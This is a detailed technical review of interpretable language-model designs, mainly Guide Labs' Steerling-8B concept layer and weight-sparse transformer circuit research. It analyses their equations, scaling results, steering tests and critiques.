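Nine people who saw only these lists tried to name each concept and rated how clearly the words pointed to a single idea. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, a borderline one in 27% and an incoherent one in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated how well various names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written. Names of different but similar concepts averaged 2.72, and names from a nearby subject category 2.08.

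The concept names therefore usually fit the words, when the words have anything in common. But the words came from labelled passages, not from Steerling-8B, so the study tested the library and not whether the model uses each concept as its name suggests.

### How the concept layer works

Steerling-8B's transformer has 32 layers and represents each position in the text by a hidden state $h$ of 4,096 numbers. The concept layer splits this into three parts:

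$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, comes from the named concepts. For each one, the layer computes an activation between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by that concept's embedding, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. It then adds the results to get $\hat{k}$. The second part, $\hat{u}$, is computed the same way from 101,196 unnamed concepts, three times as many as the named ones. Their content emerges in training. The third part, $\varepsilon$, is a residual that holds whatever the concepts leave out.

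The final step multiplies $h$ by a list of weights $W_y$ for each possible token $y$ to get the token's score, or logit. Because this step is linear, the score splits exactly into the same three parts:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Suppose a concept about coral has an activation of 0.8, and multiplying its embedding by the weights for "reef" gives 2.5. The concept then adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 to the score of "reef", and deleting that term lowers the score by exactly 2. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at any position, so a program can list every term.

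The split alone doesn't give the concepts any meaning. Training does that by minimising the sum of four losses:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{indep}}$$

The language-modelling loss, $L_{\text{LM}}$, is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong tokens.

The concept loss, $L_{\text{concept}}$, compares the named concepts with the Atlas labels. A label covers a whole passage and doesn't indicate which tokens express the concept, so the layer first combines the activations $k_t$ at the passage's masked positions into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

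$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

With activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, for example, the probability is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 0.6$.

The reconstruction loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$, trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce the part of the hidden state that the correctly labelled named concepts would leave out. The independence loss, $L_{\text{indep}}$, penalises covariance between the named and unnamed parts so that they don't carry the same information.

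To guard against leakage, Guide Labs also trained the layer for much of the time with true labels often replacing its own predictions. When Guide Labs phased the true labels out completely in a trial with a smaller model, predictions were just as good, but a score for how well the words most associated with each concept matched its name levelled off near 2.6 out of 5. The score was about 3.7 when the layer kept using true labels half the time.

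### What the residual lets through

The residual is defined as $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$, so the three parts always sum to $h$. When the trained model runs, its final step receives exactly the hidden state it would have received without a concept layer. The layer therefore describes the hidden state but, unlike a strict bottleneck, doesn't restrict what passes through it. Only training pushes the model to use the concepts, partly by randomly dropping some of the residual.

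Guide Labs' first version had no residual. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described a layer that passed on only the named and unnamed parts, and reported that models with and without the layer learned almost equally well. But in the 2026 paper's trial of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, removing the residual reduced accuracy on HellaSwag from about 36% to 31%. HellaSwag is a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, so guessing would give 25%, and the model lost nearly half its advantage over chance.

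Part of the difference may come from a memory-saving change in the 2026 design, which builds all the unnamed embeddings from 256 shared components. The unnamed part can therefore cover only 256 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions, and the named concepts or the residual must represent the rest. The 2025 description doesn't mention this restriction.

To measure how much a prediction depends on the residual, Guide Labs uses a figure it calls concept contribution:

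$$\frac{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

In Steerling-8B, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for an average of 0.876 of a token's score, rising to 0.893 after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Guide Labs reports this combined figure, so the share of the named concepts alone is unknown. If the residual adds 1 to a token's score, the combined share is 0.875 whether the named concepts add 3 and the unnamed ones 4, or the named concepts add 0.1 and the unnamed ones 6.9.

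The figure also ignores whether each part raises or lowers the score. If the named part adds 5, the unnamed part subtracts 5 and the residual is 1, the first two cancel out and the residual alone determines the score, but concept contribution is still 0.91.

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, a theoretical paper from 2026, sets a stricter condition. It requires that a model's output depend only on concepts whose meaning the user shares, so that changing anything else leaves the output the same. It measures violations with

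$$1 - \frac{\lVert Q_c^{\top} Q_f \rVert_F^2}{\text{rank}(\nabla_z f)}$$

where $Q_c$ contains the directions in which a small change to the model's internal representation $z$ affects the concepts, and $Q_f$ contains the directions that affect the output $f$. The directions in each set are at right angles and have length 1. The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $Q_c^{\top} Q_f$, and the denominator is the number of directions in $Q_f$. A score of 0 means that the output depends only on the concepts. If a representation consists of two numbers that both affect the output, and the only concept measures the first, the score is 0.5.

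The score for Steerling-8B's last step depends on which concepts are counted. Changes in almost any of the 4,096 dimensions can affect some token's logit. The 32 active named concepts cover at most 32 dimensions, so the score is at least $1 - 32/4096$, or 0.992. If all 33,732 named concepts are counted, including those too weak for the model to use, they very probably cover every dimension, and the score would be 0. Image models with random words as concepts were accurate for the same reason.

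*The Standard Interpretable Model* also requires that users be able to follow how a model combines its concepts. It allows a residual, but proposes shielding the interpretable part from it and preserving the interpretable properties in the full model. The paper reports that language models built on its theory match equivalent opaque ones, and concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how models are designed.

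Even a perfect account of the last step would leave most of Steerling-8B unexplained. The 32 layers that turn tokens into concept activations are an ordinary transformer, and Guide Labs doesn't claim that people can understand its neurons or attention heads. To estimate which input tokens mattered, the company moves each token's embedding in small steps from the mask token's embedding to its own and adds up how the output responds. The mask token is a better starting point than the blanks researchers use with other models, because Steerling-8B has learned to treat it as a missing token. But the intermediate steps mix the two embeddings, and such mixtures never occur in training. Guide Labs also retrieves training passages similar to an output, but doesn't claim that those passages caused it.

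### Does the cost grow with scale?

Guide Labs trained four families of models to find out what models lose when a concept layer is added. One family predicted the next token, as ordinary language models do, and another used diffusion, as Steerling-8B does. The other two added a concept layer to these designs. Excluding that layer, the models had between about 10 million and 6 billion parameters.

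The compute budgets the company lists for the concept models run from $10^{19}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, only a 31-fold range, although it describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, almost 250 times the largest of these budgets, so conclusions about models of its size depend on extrapolating the trend that far.

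The extra prediction loss from adding a concept layer did not grow with compute within the tested range. Ten times as much compute reduced the loss of the ordinary next-token models by 13% and that of the versions with concepts by 15%. For diffusion models, the reductions were 11% and 15%. Guide Labs calls the extra loss a small, fixed offset, but these figures suggest that it shrank as compute increased.

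The company suspects that the smallest concept models distort the comparison by doing unusually badly for their size, which makes later progress look faster. The library is the same size in every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest one but only about 4% in Steerling-8B.

To predict the loss of larger models, Guide Labs fitted a standard formula with $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

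$$L(P,D) = L_\infty + \frac{A_P}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{A_D}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other constants come from the small models. The formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and a simpler extrapolation predicted 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72. The result is encouraging, although the small models left $L_\infty$ very uncertain, with a 90% interval from about 0.1 to 2.5.

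This shows that the loss of concept models is fairly predictable, but not what the layer costs at 8 billion parameters. That would take an otherwise identical model without the layer. Guide Labs instead compares Steerling-8B with other developers' models, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives scores in per cent before and after instruction tuning. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems:

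| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Average of 7 tests before | Average of 6 tests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.6 | 44.4 | 49.2 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 44.1 | 13.1 | 29.0 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 63.0 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | – | 46.4 | – | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 65.5 | 70.3 | 78.6 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
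| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 68.4 | 48.7 | 78.3 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 61.1 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The two averages cover different sets of tests, so a drop from one to the other doesn't mean a model got worse. Steerling-8B's average was about 11% below the mean of the other models before instruction tuning and about 26% below it afterwards. The concept layer may not be responsible for these gaps, because the models also differ in their training data and in how developers tuned them. The comparison models are all old and small by late-2026 standards, so the table doesn't show whether a concept layer would work in a leading model.

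### Do the concepts get clearer in larger models?

Guide Labs also tracked four measures of interpretability: concept loss, independence loss, concept contribution and known concept alignment. To measure alignment, it lists the tokens whose scores a concept's embedding raises most. Mistral then rates from 1 to 5 how well these tokens match the concept's name and description.

All four measures improved with compute, in both next-token and diffusion models. Guide Labs fitted each one with a curve of the form

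$$m(C) = e \pm A\,C^{-\beta}$$

where $C$ is compute and $e$ is the value that the measure approaches as compute grows. These curves explained between 49% and 75% of the variation among models. Fits that used the number of parameters and the number of training tokens separately explained 62% to 94%. In those fits, the concept and independence losses improved mostly with more parameters and alignment mostly with more text, so no single way of spending a budget is best for all four.

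The two kinds of fit made these predictions for Steerling-8B before instruction tuning:

| Measure | Better if | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

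The predictions for the first, third and fourth measures were close. The independence loss was lower than one fit predicted but two and a half times what the other predicted, so its behaviour at scale is still hard to forecast.

Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 doesn't show how well it recognises concepts, because the loss is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. In Guide Labs' test of the labelling model, the model assigned about eight concepts to a passage. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. In 2025, Ismail and colleagues had used a more informative measure, based on how well activations separate passages with a concept from passages without it, and found that it stayed flat as models grew.

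Alignment is better evidence that the names mean something. In the scaling experiments, concept embeddings increasingly raised the scores of matching words, although no loss directly trained them to do so. A rating of 3.77 lies between tokens that "partially represent" the concept and tokens that mostly do. But the measure covers only which words a concept promotes, not when it becomes active. A concept called "contract law" could promote words like "clause" and "breach" and still be active in passages about sport. Another weakness is that the same model, Mistral, tagged the original passages, named the concepts and judged the match.

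### Problems that appeared only in the full run

Guide Labs chose its training settings in trials with models of about 1.5 billion parameters. The full run used 1.2 trillion tokens and took about three weeks on 320 processors. Several problems appeared during the full run that had not appeared in the trials.

The independence loss stayed low for the first two thirds of the run, then rose sharply to about 2.7. Guide Labs attributes the rise to two schedules that made training harder at the same time. The share of masked tokens was rising from about 20% to 80%, which left the model less text to work with, and the layer increasingly had to rely on its own concept predictions instead of the true labels. As a result, the named and unnamed parts began to carry overlapping information. The heavy masking also seems to have damaged the model's knowledge, since its MMLU score fell by about a quarter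 from its peak.

The model also responded poorly to steering, which means changing its output by adding a concept's embedding to the hidden states. About a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs added them. The company says this happened because training had not included such changes.

Guide Labs addressed these problems in a second stage with 150 billion more tokens. The share of masked tokens now varied evenly instead of rising, and the layer gradually stopped using the true labels. Guide Labs extended the independence loss to keep the residual separate from the named concepts too, and dropped the residual more often. It also added four short phases of steering practice on text with concept labels for each token. One new loss rewarded the model for activating the added concept, and another for raising the probability of words associated with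 it. The second loss trains something close to what the alignment measure tests, so alignment is not an independent check from this stage on.

The second stage raised the MMLU score from 29.8% to 46.4% and reduced the independence loss from 1.907 to 1.546. To test steering, Guide Labs had the model continue a fixed prompt while steering it towards each of 72 random concepts. Mistral then rated the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality:

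| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering before the second stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The harmonic mean is low if either rating is low. Steering made the concept more prominent than a prompt did but produced worse text. Even after the second stage, its overall score was no better than what the earlier model achieved with a simple description in the prompt.

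Instruction tuning then raised the independence loss to 2.863, higher than any value Guide Labs reports for the full run. The company is unsure why, but suggests that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, where an answer can involve different concepts from the question, than in ordinary text, where neighbouring passages tend to share them.

The measure may also exaggerate the change. It uses covariance, which grows when the two parts get larger, even if the correlation between them stays the same. Concept contribution rose during the same stage, which may account for some of the increase. The smaller diffusion models in the scaling experiments mostly had values between 5 and 20, so the tuned model was still better by this measure. But the increase shows that a later stage of training can undo a separation that an earlier one achieved, even with the independence loss still in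 place.

### Can people correct the model through its concepts?

If named concepts drive a model's output, changing the right ones should correct its mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel et al., 2026) tested this on 400 medical cases, several months before Guide Labs published its full account of Steerling-8B. The model had to recognise which patients needed urgent attention. A doctor wrote half the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients. Other doctors judged that 144 of the cases involved a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs.

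Without steering, Steerling-8B flagged 51 of the 144 hazardous cases (35%) and 78 of the 256 harmless ones (30%). Because the model could hardly distinguish the two, it was a poor starting point for a test of steering.

For each case, Basu and colleagues chose the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard and set their activations to fixed values between 0 and 1. They report results for the cases that the doctor wrote, where the model had missed 85 hazards and detected 47:

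| Change to the concepts | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Hazard concepts set to high but realistic values | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

The best fixed setting was 0, which switches the hazard concepts off. If these concepts made the model detect danger, turning them up should have helped instead. The difference between hazard concepts and random ones was not statistically significant ($p = 0.84$).

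The changes may mostly reflect chance. The model flagged 36% of these hazards. If its answers were random at that rate, running it again would correct about 36% of the misses and lose about 64% of the detections, which is close to the results for random concepts. Basu and colleagues generated the original answers with random sampling, so even a small, irrelevant change to the model could have changed an answer.

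The researchers explain the failure by saying that almost no concepts were active, since 99.92% of activations were below 0.01. But that leaves about 27 of the 33,732 concepts, roughly as many as the model is designed to use at once, so the low activations don't show that the named concepts have no influence. The activations of the hazard concepts are more informative. On average, they differed by only 0.002 between detected and missed hazards, so the concepts that the researchers changed apparently had little to do with whether the model detected a hazard.

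The choice of concepts may also have affected the result. Basu and colleagues describe the library as one of "supervised medical concepts", but it is a general library and only 8% of its concepts are medical. They also replaced activations inside the concept layer, whereas Guide Labs steers by adding a concept's embedding to the hidden states in several layers. The paper's main text doesn't specify which version of Steerling-8B they used, so it is unclear whether the model had already been trained to respond to steering. The result is therefore strong evidence against correcting the version they tested in this way, but weaker evidence about the version Guide Labs later described.

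For comparison, the researchers applied post-hoc methods to Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model that detected 65 of the 144 hazards. One method took the average difference between Qwen's hidden states for detected and missed hazards and added it while the model wrote its answer. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and lost only 4 of the 65 correct detections. The researchers calculated the difference from the test cases themselves, which probably helped, and they had no random control at that strength. Another method changed 20 features associated with hazards and had no effect on any answer.

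Scoring also introduced error, because a program scored each answer by searching for keywords, such as those for emergencies. A more careful version of the program raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%. The researchers argue that the scoring error doesn't bias their estimates of the effects of steering, because they scored answers with and without steering the same way.

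## Can sparse connections make a transformer readable?

A concept layer does not explain the transformer layers before it. Some researchers constrain those layers themselves so that people can trace how one quantity inside the network affects the next. Besides its attention heads, each transformer layer has a block of neurons that processes every hidden state separately. Tracing is difficult largely because a typical neuron in this block responds to several unrelated things.

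### SoLU, Backpack and CRATE

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that turns a neuron's input into its output. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each input by its softmax share:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 to four neurons become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0, so strong signals suppress weak ones. A single input of 4 among zeros stays close to 4, but four inputs of 1 each shrink to 0.25. A feature therefore has more effect if it has its own neuron than if it is spread over many.

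In blinded tests, people quickly found a clear explanation for 60% of the neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. The gain was smaller in the largest models, which had up to 50 billion parameters. On its own, SoLU made a model perform like one 30% to 50% smaller. Rescaling the neurons' outputs after SoLU restored the performance, but probably by enlarging the weak, spread-out signals that SoLU had shrunk. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU made some features easier to read and others harder to find, though they considered it a net gain.

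Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, constrained the last step instead. Their model learns several "sense vectors" for every word, each of which tends to capture a different aspect of it. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023), which applies the design to Chinese, gives the representation at position $i$ as

$$o_i = \sum_j \sum_\ell \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

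where $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of the word at position $j$ and $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ is its weight, which is never negative. Because the model scores the next word linearly from this sum, a sense vector always pushes the same words up or down, and only the strength changes with context. Hewitt and colleagues traced one source of gender bias to a particular sense vector and reduced it everywhere at once. Their model had 170 million parameters and matched a GPT-2 model with 124 million. However, the weights come from a network that reads the whole context, and nothing in the design explains why it chooses them.

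In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere introduced CRATE, a design that starts from a mathematical objective. They chose a measure of how compact and sparse the hidden states are, then derived each layer as a step that improves it. The original models classified images and had fewer than 100 million parameters. A reader knows the purpose of every layer in advance, but not what any particular neuron represents.

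### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and limited the connections between each network's parts. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Keeping half of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and 0.02, for example, would leave 0.9, 0, 0.3 and 0. A zeroed weight can return if a later training step makes it large enough.

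Training began with all the weights and usually reached the target sparsity about halfway through. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Most models had eight layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. The team also limited how many neurons and other internal values could be active at once, typically to a quarter.

The otherwise sparse model has one dense component, a table that scores every possible next token given only the current one. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Each entry is simple to interpret, since it is the score for one token following another. Because the table covers common pairs of tokens, the sparse weights don't have to store them.

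### Circuit size as a measure

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to choose between ".add" and "+=" depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, an algorithm looks for the smallest circuit that still gives the right answers. It divides the model into nodes, which are single neurons, single numbers in an attention head's queries, keys or values, and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to the hidden state. It then learns which nodes to keep by minimising

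$$\text{task loss} + k \times \text{number of nodes kept}$$

where $k$ sets how strongly it favours small circuits. A deleted node stays fixed at its average value on the training text, so it no longer responds to the input. The target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%. The size of the circuit is the number of edges, or non-zero weights, that connect the remaining nodes. The team's measure of interpretability is the geometric mean of this number over the 20 tasks.

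The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit from an otherwise intact sparse model made the model much worse at the task, so the circuits seem to be necessary as well as sufficient.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the team studied three circuits by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. The team chose these three because they looked simple.

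### How the model closes a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for matching them has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type.

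Suppose the detector gives the opening quote an attention score of 8 and each of 19 other tokens a 0. After softmax, the quote gets 99% of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head's output is close to +1 or −1, and the last step predicts the matching mark.

The explanation is slightly incomplete because it treats the head's query as a constant, although the query varies somewhat with the text. Fixing the query at a constant value across the training text increased the model's loss by 18% as much as removing the head's output did. Some nodes also had roles outside this task. But only 41 edges connect the four main components to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues think that someone could have understood the circuit without starting from a particular task.

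### A failure predicted from the circuit

Another circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far to measure how deeply the list is nested. A later head predicts two closing brackets if this average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 2/10 = 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. A flat list has an average of 0.1 and gets one closing bracket. But after 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 2/40 = 0.05, so we would expect the model to wrongly predict only one closing bracket.

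The researchers tested this on the full, unpruned model, which did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The circuit also suggested the opposite error, since extra opening brackets earlier in the text should raise the average. Putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list did make the model predict two closing brackets.

People used the model's structure to predict mistakes they had not yet seen, which is stronger evidence of transparency than the circuit's size.

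The bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the one for strings. The researchers merged some redundant parts by hand, and the circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. They doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. They could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

### What growth does to the circuits

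Making a sparse model wider without adding non-zero weights improved both its predictions and its interpretability. Each neuron then has fewer connections, and training can arrange the connections in more ways. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Training on more text generally improved predictions but made the circuits larger.

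These results cover only small models. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its specialised matrix units but only about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip, and scattered non-zero weights usually can't use the faster units. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will always be less efficient than dense ones and are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the leading models. They suggest building a series of sparse models up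 to the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and looking for patterns that also occur in dense models.

Large parts of the computation in even the existing models "remain uninterpreted", according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

### Does a pruned circuit show what the full model does?

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

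Drori then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a phrase containing a man's name and "when" after one containing a woman's name. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore create a behaviour by choosing what to delete, instead of revealing one that was already there.

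Pruning also changed what nodes did. In one circuit, a node responded to men's names in the full model but to women's names after pruning. In another, the attention head in the full model found the name in the sentence, but after pruning it spread its attention evenly over all the words.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The sentences used for pruning always named two people of different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second name. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability of almost zero.

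Part of the problem may be that Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average value. This usually produced smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that using averages would have made them more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A researcher replying to the post pointed out that, in a large network, an algorithm can choose deletions whose effects cancel out. Deleting random or deliberately difficult combinations of the supposedly irrelevant nodes would be a stricter test.

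Drori's findings are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training itself. They also don't undermine the bracket result, because the long lists caused errors in the full model. But a small circuit isn't enough to show that a model works in a simple way, so the 16-fold difference needs confirmation with a stricter method.

### Bridges to dense models

Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI work, writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a special model is a downside, but the team accepts it because training this way makes the circuits "really clean". Bridges are the team's attempt to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones.

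A bridge translates between the hidden states of a dense model and those of a sparse model with the same number of layers. There is one before every attention step and every block of neurons. The sparse model and the bridges train together, with penalties for three kinds of error:

- The translated hidden states differ from the real ones.
- The sparse model makes different predictions from the dense model when it takes over from a translated dense state.
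- The dense model's predictions change when it continues from a translated sparse state.

A researcher can then find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change its value and translate that change into the dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this with a four-layer dense model. For text containing a double-quoted string, they changed the sparse model's quote-type node to represent a single quote. The translated change sharply increased the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote. In another test, they changed a node that detects lines ending in a colon, such as "while True:". The dense model became more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

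These tests show that a feature found in the sparse model can help steer a dense one, but not that the two models compute the feature in the same way. They also covered only two tasks in a four-layer model, which is far smaller than a modern language model. The team suggests training bridged sparse models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, rather than trying to explain everything a large model does.

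### Explaining one weight at a time

Pruning starts from a task, so it can't explain weights that no chosen task uses. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead tried to explain single weights across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess at when the weight matters. One good guess for a weight in the OpenAI model was "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

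To test a guess $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ applies and calculated

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the original model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ applies. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350, and restoring it where $f$ applies lowers the loss to 2.341. The recovery is then 0.9. Restoring the weight everywhere else should recover almost nothing. A weight passes if restoring it where its best guess applies recovers at least 75% of the effect, restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the guess applies to no more than half of all tokens.

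The table shows the share of non-zero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten further samples of text:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

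Drori's two models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training text, whereas Pythia-70m, a small general language model, was also trained on different data. The sparse models did better whichever language model wrote the guesses, but the rates varied by up to 30 percentage points, so the ranking is more reliable than any single rate.

About 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model still have no reliable explanation. Some may have a simple role that the test can't express, because its programs mostly looked at one to three neighbouring tokens. Even the successful explanations show only where a weight matters, not what it does there. In one neuron that responds to numbers, for example, different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. That is more detailed than the label "detects numbers", but it doesn't explain how the model uses the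 number.

### Making existing models sparse

A cheaper option is to start from a finished dense model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix $W$ with a product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

Replacing $W$ with two matrices, $A$ and $B$, adds a layer of intermediate units. A unit that reads from 5 inputs and writes to 8 outputs has 13 edges to inspect but contributes to 40 entries of the original matrix. The algorithm chooses $A$ and $B$ so that their combined outputs match those of $W$ on a small sample of text.

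Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in the smallest GPT-2, leaving 26.8 million non-zero weights. Small errors accumulated from layer to layer, giving a loss of 3.90. Retraining only the non-zero values reduced it to 3.44, slightly better than the 3.45 of a model the team had trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of weights. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text, while training the other model took 2.9 billion.

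That comparison leaves out GPT-2's original training, so the method saves effort only if a dense model already exists. The decomposed model keeps about a third as many weights as the original matrices had, far more than the 1 in 1,000 kept in OpenAI's sparsest models. On two of four tasks, the circuits in the decomposed model and the sparse-trained model were about equally compact. On the other two, deleting the circuits found in the decomposed model hurt its answers, but deleting those found in the sparse-trained model hardly did.

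The largest model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, has 27 billion parameters, but the team replaced only one of its matrices. They examined the meaning of only six units in GPT-2, four of which seemed to concern numbers or quantities. The decomposition isn't unique, so a different text sample or starting point could produce different units. Yan and colleagues present the circuits as explanations of particular tasks, not as a complete account of the model.

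### Larger models with other kinds of sparsity

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) scaled to models of up to 7 billion parameters by making only the attention sparse. They gave each link between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed. A closed gate blocks the link completely, unlike a small ordinary attention weight, which still lets some information through. They then retrained existing models to keep as few gates open as possible without exceeding a set loss. In OLMo-7B, only 0.44% of the links stayed open, while the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

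On the tasks studied, circuits in the retrained models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. The blocks of neurons were still dense, so it is easier to see where information moves but not what the neurons do with it.

Other designs limit the number of active neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. A language model described each neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to judge which new passages would activate it. Its judgments were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons could almost fully reproduce the prediction, and the median was 12.

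Korznikov and colleagues found that, within the range they tested, reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 did not worsen predictions if the layers were also about 2.3 times wider. They see this as a possible route to larger readable models, but they tested it only on their small one.

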